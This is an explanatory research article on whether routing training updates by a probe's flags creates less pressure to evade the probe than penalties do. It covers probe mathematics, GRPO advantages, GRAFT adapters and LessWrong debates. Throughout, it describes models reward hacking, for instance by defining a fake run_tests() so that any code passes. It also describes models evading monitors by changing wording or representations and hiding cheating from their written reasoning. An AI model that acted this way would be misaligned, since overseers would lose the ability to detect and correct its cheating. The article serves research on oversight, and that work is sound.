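# Does routing training updates on a probe's signal create less pressure to evade the probe than penalizing flagged outputs?

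## What is a probe, and how can training use its alarms?

A probe is a small classifier that detects a behaviour or concept from a neural network's internal activations. Developers of large language models use probes mainly as monitors, which are detectors of unwanted outputs. A probe can flag a request for help with a cyberattack, for example, or an answer in which the model cheats on its task. Training can also use these flags. The obvious way is to penalize flagged outputs by reducing their reward, but the model may then learn to evade the probe while continuing the bad behaviour. Routing, a newer method, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the flag only to decide which of the model's parameters an update may change. Whether this weakens the incentive to evade the probe depends on how probes work, what training rewards, and where the flag enters training.

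### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers that later layers use to compute the next token. If these vectors differ systematically between honest and deceptive outputs, a classifier can detect the difference.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the usual procedure. They collect texts with yes-or-no labels, run them through the model, save the vectors from one layer near the middle, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The simplest version is a linear probe. It has one list of weights, w, as long as an activation vector x. For each token it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (written w · x), and then it averages over the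 n tokens of the text:

score = σ( b + (1/n) Σ w · x )

Here b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far the text's activations lie along it.

Averaging works badly when a few incriminating lines sit inside a long and otherwise ordinary answer. An attention probe therefore learns which tokens to weigh. It first passes each activation vector through a small network, which gives a new vector y, and then uses two learned lists, q and v:

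score = Σ exp(q · y) (v · y) / Σ exp(q · y)

The term v · y is the evidence from one token, and exp(q · y) is that token's weight in the average. Larger versions add several such averages, and a variant called MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring token instead. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, chose a probe from this family because the scores of their earlier averaging probes depended strongly on answer length, and the model easily evaded those probes as its answers grew longer.

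Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues built probes that matched the accuracy of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

A probe's score becomes an alarm only when someone picks a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of bad outputs that the probe catches, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Wong and colleagues took a probe trained on general examples of deception and tested it on cheating in code. At a threshold of 0.85, it caught 13% of the cheating answers and flagged 0.8% of the other answers. At 0.48 it caught 51% and flagged 9.6%, and at 0.29 it caught 88% and flagged 39.7%. They had picked the 0.29 threshold to give a 10% false positive rate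 on the probe's own validation data, so moving to a new kind of text roughly quadrupled that rate.

A probe with a good overall score can still leave many bad outputs unflagged during training. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a linear probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning a random falsifying run outscored a random clean one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

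### Reward hacking and the update

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. For example, Wong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, medium and hard programming problems, such as finding the median of two sorted lists. An answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the answer, run_tests(). The flaw is that if the answer defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one. The model can therefore write a test that checks nothing, and any solution then passes and earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Before training, the model solved about 20% of these problems, so a fake test was a much more reliable way to earn the reward. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

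The training method in that experiment was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, 16 in this case, and a program scores each one. The trainer then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

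The update changes the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The formula does not distinguish a correct solution from a fake test, so if both earn 3.5, the update makes both more likely.

### Five places for the alarm

A monitor can supply the missing distinction, and developers can put it to work at five different points.

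| Use | What the trainer does with a flagged output | What the alarm can change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss term | Adds the probe's score to the training loss and differentiates through the probe | The activations directly, even if the text stays the same |
| Penalty | Subtracts reward | The advantage, and so the size and direction of the update |
| Screening | Drops the output from the update | Which outputs the model learns from |
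| Routing | Lets the output update only a designated set of parameters | Where in the model the learning happens |
| Evaluation only | Trains on the output as usual and records the alarm | Nothing in the update; only the developer's later decisions |

The loss term needs a probe or another monitor that the trainer can differentiate. The other four uses need only a verdict, so a language model judge or a simple programmed rule can replace the probe. Much of the evidence on routing comes from programmed rules, and it applies to probes only to the extent that the two kinds of monitor fail in similar ways.

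Penalties come in two forms. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every flagged output, while a progressive penalty grows with the probe's score and so gives the model more information about what the probe measures. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, shows that a penalty's effect can depend heavily on its detector. With the best detector, the penalty reduced the cheating rate to 1.5%, but the model evaded a penalty based on word frequencies by changing its wording.

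Screening, which some papers call filtering, is milder. The version that Wong and colleagues tested excludes a flagged answer from the group's mean and standard deviation. It also sets that answer's contribution to the reward-driven part of the update to zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the flagged hack.

Routing keeps the flagged output and its reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new parameters to a model, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Flagged outputs update only the forget adapter. After training, the developer removes this adapter (a step called ablation), hoping to remove the bad behaviour with it.

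### Evasion pressure

Evasion pressure is the extent to which training favours unwanted behaviour that escapes the monitor over the same behaviour when it is caught. To illustrate with the coding environment's rewards, suppose a group of 16 answers contains two correct solutions, two hacks and twelve wrong answers that compile, and the probe flags one hack and misses the other. The advantages below use a penalty of 3.0, Wong and colleagues' default.

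| Answer | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions (2) | +1.7 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Hack that the probe misses (1) | +1.7 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Hack that the probe flags (1) | +1.7 | −0.5 | no update |
| Wrong answers (12) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without a monitor, the two hacks do equally well. The gap between them is about 2.6 under the penalty and 2.0 under screening, even though screening doesn't penalize any outputs. The missed hack even gains a little when the other is caught, because the group's average falls.

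Such a gap does harm only if the model can learn what separates missed hacks from flagged ones. It can't learn this from random misses, but it can if the monitor has a blind spot, a kind of unwanted output that it systematically fails to flag. Ward and colleagues built a toy case in which a model answers simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and a flawed reward adds 0.1 for each intensifying word. Their monitor is a programmed rule that flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged outputs, the model settled on "indeed" and kept the extra reward without setting off an alarm.

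Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model moves to outputs that the probe already misclassified before training, much as the toy model moved to "indeed". Neither the probe nor the model's representation of such text changes. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the probe misses outputs it would have caught on the original model.

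The two kinds of evasion can be told apart by running a text that the trained model wrote through both that model and the original, and applying the probe to each. If the score is low on the original model too, the text itself evades the probe. Representation drift is the score on the trained model minus the score on the original. For example, a hack that scores 0.7 on the original and 0.4 on the trained model has a drift of −0.3. A clearly negative drift on hacks indicates representation evasion. Wong and colleagues consider representation evasion more worrying because it may also break other interpretability tools, and a person reading the outputs would not notice it.

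A developer can rule out representation evasion of the training probe by always computing the probe's score on a frozen copy of the original model. This requires an extra pass through the copy for each output, and semantic evasion remains possible.

### Losing the monitor

A penalty can leave the developer worse off than no penalty if the model keeps cheating but stops setting off the probe. The developer then can't tell from the record that the penalty has failed, whereas continued alarms would have let them stop the run or repair the reward. Ward and colleagues describe this risk with one of their own penalized models, which had dropped the only kind of hack that the monitor could detect and taken up another. A developer with only that monitor might conclude that the model was free of hacks.

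The natural safeguard is to keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for checking. In *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, Yudelson tested whether such a monitor stays reliable. He trained Qwen3-8B against one monitor at a time, on a coding task with an easy hack, and recorded the scores of several others. He distinguishes evasion from degradation. When the model evades a monitor, its hacks score lower than before, so the old threshold misses them. The hacks may still score above honest answers, in which case a new threshold can separate them again. Degradation means that the scores of hacks and honest answers overlap more, so no threshold fully restores the monitor's earlier performance.

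Both happened to monitors that were not used in training. In one run that used a weak language-model judge for the penalty, the AUROC of a stronger judge outside the training loop fell from 0.996 to 0.810, because honest answers had started to look suspicious too. Training against a probe also degraded the language-model judges on average. The error bars are wide and the experiments cover one model in one environment, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings. But the results do show that a monitor can become less reliable even when it isn't used in training.

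### The rule against training on interpretability signals

The fear of losing monitors is older than these experiments. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included it in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, now published as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

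The best-known form of the rule comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He wrote that developers may train on a model's final output but never on what an interpretability technique reveals about how the model got there, because they use that technique to detect misbehavior. He was responding to an OpenAI experiment that penalized a model for suspicious written reasoning. The penalty worked at first, but with more training the model kept reward hacking and stopped mentioning it.

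By Mowshowitz's reading, any use of a monitor's information that affects the model breaks the rule, so screening and routing break it along with penalties. Evaluation is not wholly exempt either, because a developer who fixes the training environment after every alarm removes the hacks that the monitor can find and leaves the ones it can't. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility, though they had seen no evidence of it.

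Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the coding study, argued in February 2026 against a blanket taboo on using model internals in training. He said that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason to accept proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should do the right thing for the right reason. He also expected training to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than honest work is to learn. A result from Wong and colleagues is consistent with this, although it involves no probe. When they swapped in easier problems, on which honest work earns the reward more often, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

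Nanda argued for researching these methods and did not claim that developers of frontier models should adopt them now. He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe while the model trains, since they might produce a model that no probe can read. His list of unknowns included how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it.

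## Why does penalizing a probe's alarms teach a model to evade it?

Nanda asked how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. The mathematics of training partly answers this question. A developer can add the probe's score to the training loss or subtract it from the reward. Both methods favor a high task reward and a low probe score, but only the loss term directly trains the model to disguise its activations. A reward penalty puts less direct pressure on the model, and people who have thought about it disagree on where that pressure leads.

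### The loss and the reward

Let t be a text that the model writes, π(t) the probability that the model gives it, R(t) its task reward and p(t) the probe's score. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer wants a high value of

J = Σ π(t) (R(t) − λp(t))

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. The model's parameters affect J in two places. They determine π(t), and they also determine the activations h that the model computes for a given text, so p(t) can change while the text stays the same.

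The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast it changes with each parameter. By the product rule, the gradient of J has two parts:

∇J = Σ ∇π(t) (R(t) − λp(t)) − λ Σ π(t) ∇p(t)

No trainer can add up all possible texts. But ∇π equals π ∇log π, which turns both sums into averages (written E) that the trainer can estimate from a sample of the model's own texts:

∇J = E[(R − λp) ∇log π] − λE[∇p]

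We call the first average the text term because it changes how likely the model is to write each text. The other, −λE[∇p], is the activation term. With each text held fixed, it lowers the probe's score by changing the model's activations for that text.

A reward penalty uses the text term and omits the activation term. The trainer runs the probe, subtracts its score from the reward, and treats that score as a fixed number, like a unit test result. In GRPO, this number goes into the advantage, which multiplies ∇log π. The trainer never differentiates the probe, so nothing directly rewards the model for writing the same text with different activations.

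With a loss term, the activation term comes back. The loss, L, is the quantity that training reduces. If the trainer minimizes L + λp(h), the gradient passes back through the probe into h. For the linear probe described earlier, with weights w and a text of n tokens, the derivative of the score with respect to one token's activation vector is

p(1 − p) w / n

The update therefore pushes the activations away from the direction the probe reads. This gives training thousands of numbers to learn from for every token, while a reward penalty gives it one number for the whole text.

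Suppose a model writes the same flagged hack in all 16 samples of a group. With a reward penalty, all 16 earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't update the parameters. With a loss term, the update still pushes the activations away from the probe's direction w, so the model can keep writing the same hack while the probe's score falls.

According to an August 2026 review on the AI safety forum LessWrong, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) proves that standard policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, put no direct pressure on a model to disguise its activations, though a penalty still makes flagged outputs less likely.

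*From Outcome to Representation* (2026), which traces the internal components behind a model's reasoning, includes a derivation with a compatible result. It shows that changing an activation affects the expected reward only by making some texts more or less likely. The derivation assumes that the reward depends on the text alone. That assumption fails when a probe reads the model in training, because changing the activation then also changes the reward directly. This direct effect is the activation term that the penalty leaves out.

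The assumption does hold when the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model. Training can't change the copy's activations, so ∇p is zero and the reward penalty follows the full gradient of J. Wong and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments used a frozen copy. Their probe reads the model being trained, which they consider the most realistic setting for large training runs, and the omitted term matters in that setting.

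### What the penalty still rewards

Omitting the activation term does not weaken the text term, which still favours missed hacks over flagged ones, as in the group of 16 answers described earlier.

Whether the model starts hacking at all depends on what else it could do to earn reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violating the rules still earns more reward on average than following them, even after the penalties, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of the developer's intentions. Baum expects further training to make such an agent better at evading the monitor. In Baum's view, a better monitor can help but doesn't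 remove the underlying incentive.

The condition in this argument does a lot of work, and Wong and colleagues' coding environment allows a calculation of when it holds. With the rewards and the penalty given earlier, if the monitor catches a share r of the successful hacks, the average one earns

3.5 − 3r

When hacking typically began to rise quickly, the model solved about 35% of the problems. If a monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 1.05 for correctness and loses 0.3 to false alarms, for a total reward of 1.25. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns 0.8, less than an honest attempt. The two earn the same reward when the monitor catches 75% of hacks, and at 50% the average hack earns 2.0.

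So a monitor's average catch rate before training is a poor guide to its effect. If it catches 90% of hacks overall but only 50% of one particular form, a model can gain reward from that form even though hacking in general loses reward. The text term then selects for that form, and the average catch rate falls as it spreads. Wong and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a monitor's mistakes have no pattern that a model could learn. They simulated such monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. At 90% and even 70% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy.

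The same arithmetic shows why the model needs to be able to solve tasks honestly. At its initial solve rate of 20%, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, the same as a hack that the monitor catches 90% of the time.

A penalty can also fail because it is too small, without any evasion. A high cheating rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned to hide anything. In the code-generation experiments of *HACKTRACE*, a detected shortcut could still earn more reward than an honest failure when the penalty weight was 1 or less. After 120 training steps at a weight of 1, models were still cheating on 30–39% of attempts. At 0.5, the cheating rate was 81% with the study's own detector and 53% with a rival detector.

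Longer training at a weight of 1 then produced a result that was unexpected given Baum's argument. Between steps 260 and 360, the models penalized with the study's own detector stopped cheating entirely and honestly passed 21.3% of attempts. Those penalized with the rival detector cheated on 50.9% of attempts. The comparison covers only six pairs of runs in one setting, but it shows that more training against a monitor doesn't always lead to more evasion. A detector without an easily learned blind spot can keep working for at least a few hundred steps.

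### How the pressure could reach the activations

The pressure described so far favors some texts over others, which explains semantic evasion. Explaining representation evasion takes a further step, because two sets of activations for the same text are never compared when the reward is assigned.

The step may come from the fact that all texts share the same parameters. When training makes one text more likely, it also slightly changes the activations that the model computes for every other text. For a small step of plain gradient ascent, the effect on the probe's score for some other text s is approximately

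change in p(s) ≈ η Σ A(t) [∇log π(t) · ∇p(s)]

where η is the step size, A(t) is the advantage of a sampled text t, and the sum runs over the sample. The dot product measures whether the parameter changes that make t more likely also raise the probe's score on s. If it is negative and t has a positive advantage, the score on s falls. The reward doesn't require a fall, but nothing in the formula prevents one either.

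One hypothesis for why the score might fall systematically is that training strengthens an internal route to the hack that the probe misses. Suppose the model's activations represent a fake test as cheating in some contexts, where the probe detects it, and as ordinary test code in others, where the probe misses it. The undetected hacks come mostly from the ordinary-code route, so their positive advantages strengthen it. If that route then takes over in contexts where the model used to represent the hack as cheating, the result is representation evasion, even though no single update rewarded different activations for a fixed text.

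Nobody has yet traced such a takeover inside a model. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a similar idea about motives, in which highly rewarding a behaviour makes the model more skilled at it and also reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on. In this account, the effect carries over more strongly to more similar tasks. The framework is informal and includes no measurements of activations, so it helps illustrate the hypothesis but adds little evidence for it. A direct test would have to identify the two routes before training and then measure, on the same texts, whether one displaces the other more often with a penalty than without.

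### The dispute on LessWrong

In September 2026, a critic on LessWrong disputed the claim that reward penalties put no direct pressure on activations. The critic argued that reinforcement learning is meant for problems where no useful gradient is available, and that it still finds good solutions. Moving the probe from the loss into the reward would therefore lead to the same evasive optimum, only more slowly. The slower pace might even do harm, because a weak push against lying gives the model more time to come across lies that the probe misses. The critic imagined a probe that misses only one lying output in 10,000 and expected training to find that output anyway.

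Others replied that reinforcement learning optimizes the policy (the probabilities of outputs) and affects internal representations only indirectly, so it should produce evasive texts rather than disguised activations. The critic answered that the representations are part of the same network. Since a language model takes its own earlier tokens as input, its representations also depend partly on the text it has generated.

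On the question of a common optimum, the derivation favours the replies. A model that keeps hacking with activations that the probe misreads does have a higher J, so the critic has correctly described what the developer's objective rewards. But a reward penalty doesn't climb J when the probe reads the live model. The usual convergence results assume that the parameters affect the reward only through the model's outputs. Consider any small change to the parameters that alters the activations and leaves the probability of every text as it was. The vector ∇log π has no component in that direction for any text, so the text term, which is an average of such vectors, has none either. Extra training steps don't supply it. (This is exact only for plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter separately and can add some movement in such directions.)

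The critic has the better argument about undetected texts, though how quickly they become common depends on the setting. A standard coding run in Wong and colleagues' study had 400 steps with 256 outputs each, or about 102,000 outputs. An output with a one in 10,000 chance would appear about ten times. If it were the only answer in its group of 16 to earn the full reward, its advantage would be almost 4, well above any in the earlier example. If these outputs shared a learnable feature, each would make the next more likely, and ten could be enough to start a runaway process. But at the starting solve rate, the same run would also contain about 20,000 correct solutions, which push the model towards honest work. A much longer run, or a task the model can hardly ever solve honestly, would offer less protection against a runaway process.

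One of the replies showed how to change a model's activations without changing its outputs. Each layer of the model reads from and writes to a shared vector, the residual stream. The construction multiplies every weight matrix that reads from this stream by a matrix A, and every one that writes to it by the inverse of A. The two changes cancel, so the model produces the same outputs, but every feature now points in a new direction and the old probe no longer works.

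This construction proves that outputs don't determine activations, so a reward based on outputs can't by itself require the model to hide features from the probe or to keep them where the probe can detect them. It shows that the text term doesn't favor one representation over another, but not that training leaves representations unchanged. Wong and colleagues measured representation drift under a reward-only penalty, mostly at and near the layer their probe monitored. The "no direct pressure" result is right about the terms of a single update, but it doesn't reliably predict how a whole training run will change the activations.

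Another LessWrong commenter has guessed that evasion learned from rewards might be worse than evasion learned through a loss term, because it would carry over to more probes. This is plausible because a loss term pushes activations away from one probe's direction, which other probes may not read, whereas a change in the text affects everything that reads the text. The closest evidence comes from language-model judges. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs that penalized outputs using a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Wong and colleagues caution that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak. There is also no loss-term run to compare with these, so the results don't settle whether the guess is right about probes.

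### Evidence from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have penalized this reasoning in much the same way as they might penalize a probe's alarms. The parallel is useful but imperfect. If c is the reasoning and a the answer, the probability of the whole output splits up as

log π(c, a) = log π(c) + log π(a | c)

The model samples its reasoning word by word, so the reasoning has its own probability, π(c), which a penalty can lower even if the answer stays the same. The model computes its activations from the text instead of sampling them, so they have no such probability. A reward penalty should therefore change written reasoning more easily than it changes activations.

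*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage with more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety and security report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% drop was in the frequency of hacking-related terms, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If that rise tracks the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On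 this rough estimate, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each hack, and a developer who read it as a 61% drop in cheating would have been badly wrong.

Google also compared this run with a similar, later one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes the penalty a much more likely cause of the decline in the first run than ordinary training, although the comparison rests on very few runs.

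*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) had already reported this pattern in the OpenAI experiment that prompted Mowshowitz's warning. Google's accident shows the same pattern at a second developer and provides figures for the cheating that the model stopped mentioning.

A penalty can affect reasoning even if the monitor never reads it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026), as cited by Wong and colleagues, found that monitors that read only the final output may also lead to obfuscated reasoning. The split of log π(c, a) shows one way this can happen. The advantage multiplies both parts, so if an answer escapes the monitor, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Baum similarly argues from incentives alone that training can favour motivated reasoning, which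 justifies a rewarded violation, even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

This is the closest parallel to the hypothesis about internal routes, since in both cases training would reinforce whatever led to an undetected output. But the parallel does not extend to activations. A reward can directly favour one piece of reasoning over another because the model samples both, while the activations for a fixed text can change only through the parameters that all texts share.

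## What does routing change in the training update?

A reward penalty changes how strongly training makes an output more or less likely. Routing leaves that strength unchanged and changes which parameters the update reaches. If routing did only this, a flagged hack and a missed hack with the same reward would become more likely by the same amount, so training would not favor hacks that the probe misses. But a flag that also shrinks an output's update acts like a small penalty. Even when flagged and missed hacks gain equally, they do so in the model that writes the outputs during training, which is not quite the same as the model the developer deploys.

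### From masked gradients to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the general idea. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts at the loss and works backwards through the network, multiplying derivatives along each connection. Gradient routing also multiplies by a mask, a number the developer chooses for each piece of training data. A mask of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a value in between weakens it.

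The code for this takes one line. If a is an activation and m is its mask, the network passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum equals a for any mask, so the model computes the same output as before. Only the part multiplied by m can carry a learning signal back to earlier parameters.

Such masks let a developer influence where in the network a topic is represented. Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model and, wherever the next word was "California", let the gradient reach only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry. Oregon, Colorado and Texas ranked not far below it, so the masks had also affected related words to which they were never applied.

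They turned this into a method for removing knowledge, in three stages called expand, route and ablate. In one experiment, the aim was a model that writes children's stories but knows little about forests and trees:

1. **Expand:** add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route:** train the model on all the stories, but on selected words in the forest stories, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers.
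3. **Ablate:** delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

Dropping the forest stories from the training data, the obvious alternative to routing, worked very well when all of them were labelled. When only some were labelled, routing removed more of the topic than dropping the labelled ones did. But routing more data made the model worse at other stories.

The same paper contains the closest precedent for routing against reward hacking. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The developer wants it to go to the diamond but can tell the two apart only on some squares, and the agent can see which squares those are. No reward function can specify the right behaviour, because the reward can't depend on something the developer doesn't know. When Cloud and colleagues penalized the ghost visits they could observe, the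 agent learned to avoid those ghosts and to visit nearby ones they couldn't observe.

The routed agent had two small expert networks, one for each kind of square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. An episode that ended on an observable square updated only the matching expert, and the gate learned to favour that expert. All other episodes updated the network in the usual way. After training, the developers steered the agent by using only the diamond expert. When they could observe only 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight. In this very simple grid world, as in the later experiments, the agent may learn the unwanted behaviour, and the labels determine which part of the network learns it.

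*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) changes the original method in two ways that matter for language models. The original masks block gradients at activations, which also alters the updates to parameters further back, but still lets the weights that take those activations as input learn from the unwanted data. The newer method instead computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It also trains on some of the wanted data with the removable parameters switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

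Others have since used the idea for access control. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users.

### GRAFT, step by step

Ward and colleagues combined these pieces into GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), a version for reinforcement learning. Their motivation was the loss of monitors described earlier (Hu, Ward and colleagues, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026).

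Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a small network that spreads the activation vector over many neurons and then compresses the result again. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons beside each MLP. These are the retain adapter and the forget adapter. For an input x, the layer now computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter's contribution and g_F the forget adapter's. Both are zero at the start, so the adapters have no effect until training changes them. In Qwen3-8B, the largest model that the team trained with reinforcement learning, the two adapters together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters.

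Ward and colleagues tried LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, and found that it separated behaviour less well than separate neurons. LoRA adds a correction to an existing weight matrix. Two such corrections add together, so if each could be any matrix, every unflagged output would give both the same gradient. They would tend to learn the same things, and removing one would do little to separate behaviour.

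Training then repeats the first four of these steps, and the fifth comes at the end:

1. The model writes groups of outputs with both adapters on. A program scores each output and the monitor checks it, but a flag doesn't change the score.
2. The trainer computes the advantages. It subtracts the average reward of the group's unflagged outputs and divides by the standard deviation of all the group's rewards.
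3. Unflagged outputs, which may include missed hacks, update both adapters. Flagged outputs update only the forget adapter, with double weight.
4. The model also writes some outputs with only the retain adapter on, and these update only that adapter. They come from an anchor environment, ideally a similar task whose reward has no flaw to exploit.
5. The developer ablates the forget adapter and deploys the rest.

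Without the anchor outputs, no update would ever act directly on what the model writes once the forget adapter is gone.

The third step can treat outputs separately because outputs in GRPO affect one another only through the advantage. Once the trainer has computed the advantages, the update is a sum with one term per output, and each term can go to a different place. Let f be 1 for a flagged output and 0 for any other, and let A be its advantage. Then a text t from the first step contributes

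retain adapter: (1 − f) · A · ∇log π(t)

forget adapter: (1 + f) · A · ∇log π(t)

where each gradient covers only that adapter's parameters. The two weights are 1 and 1 without a flag and 0 and 2 with one. They always add up to 2.

### Four treatments of the same three answers

The toy case about the colour of a banana shows what these weights do. A correct answer earns 1.0 and an intensifying word adds 0.1. The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed".

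Suppose the model has only three answers. It gives a plain correct answer with probability 0.90, adds "actually" with probability 0.08, and adds "indeed" with probability 0.02. These probabilities are invented, and the real model began with "indeed" as the more common hack. The table gives the advantages before division by the standard deviation, for a group with exactly these proportions and a penalty of 2.

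| Answer | No intervention | Penalty | Screening | Routing, retain adapter | Routing, forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.010 | +0.150 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| "Actually" (flagged) | +0.090 | −1.750 | no update | no update | +0.196 |
| "Indeed" (missed) | +0.090 | +0.250 | +0.098 | +0.098 | +0.098 |

Without an intervention, the average reward is 1.01 and both hacks earn 0.09 more than that. The penalty lowers the reward for "actually" to −0.9 and the average to 0.85. The plain answer now scores above average, as the developer wanted, but "indeed" scores even higher. Screening leaves out "actually" and compares the other two answers with their own average of about 1.002.

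Routing uses that same average, and "Actually" and "Indeed" each have an advantage of 0.098. For "Actually", this counts double in the forget adapter and not at all in the retain adapter. For "Indeed", it counts once in each. Each hack therefore receives 0.196 across both adapters, so the full model gains nothing by switching from one to the other. The evasion pressure, measured as the gap between the missed and the flagged hack, is 2.0 under the penalty, about 0.1 under screening and zero for the full model under routing.

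The gap between "indeed" and the plain answer is 0.1 under every treatment, because the flawed reward adds 0.1 for a word that the monitor can't detect. A larger penalty wouldn't close the gap, since it raises the advantages of both answers by the same amount.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change the size of this gap over time. Under the penalty, the very low reward for "actually" initially spreads the rewards out, and the standard deviation is 0.52. Dividing by it shrinks the 0.1 lead of "indeed" over the plain answer to about 0.2, compared with 3.3 without an intervention. Once the model has stopped using "actually", the rewards are almost equal, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, and the same lead becomes 6.9. A penalty can therefore look successful for a while, as flagged hacks disappear and missed hacks hardly grow, and then speed up the move to the missed hack.

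The comparison also holds for more than three answers. Let M be the average reward of all outputs, q the probability that an output goes unflagged, and U the average reward of the unflagged outputs. Before the division, the average updates are

no intervention: ∇M

penalty of size λ: ∇M + λ∇q

screening: q∇U

The term λ∇q makes unflagged outputs more likely, whether they are honest work or undetected hacks. Screening has no such term. It raises the average reward among outputs that already go unflagged, and it can do so by replacing honest answers with missed hacks. Under routing, the retain adapter receives the same average signal as in screening, q∇U. The forget adapter receives the rest of the update, so the full model still moves roughly in the direction of ∇M, as it would without a monitor.

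### How the flag could leak back into the reward

That last claim depends on the details of GRAFT. Leaving the reward alone isn't enough to keep a flag from acting as one.

The doubling in the third step is the simplest case. If a flagged output updated the forget adapter with a weight of 1 instead of 2, it would reach only half of the trainable parameters, and the update would reinforce a flagged hack about half as much as a missed hack with the same reward. This would penalize flagged hacks by halving their advantage.

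For a small step of plain gradient ascent of size η, the gain in the log-probability of text t under the full model is approximately

η A [ (1 − f) G_R + (1 + f) G_F ]

where G_R is the squared length of the gradient of log π(t) in the retain adapter's parameters and G_F is the same for the forget adapter. If the two are equal, the flag f cancels out and the gain is 2ηAG either way. This is why Ward and colleagues give both adapters the same number of parameters. They expect the method to work with unequal adapters too but haven't tested it.

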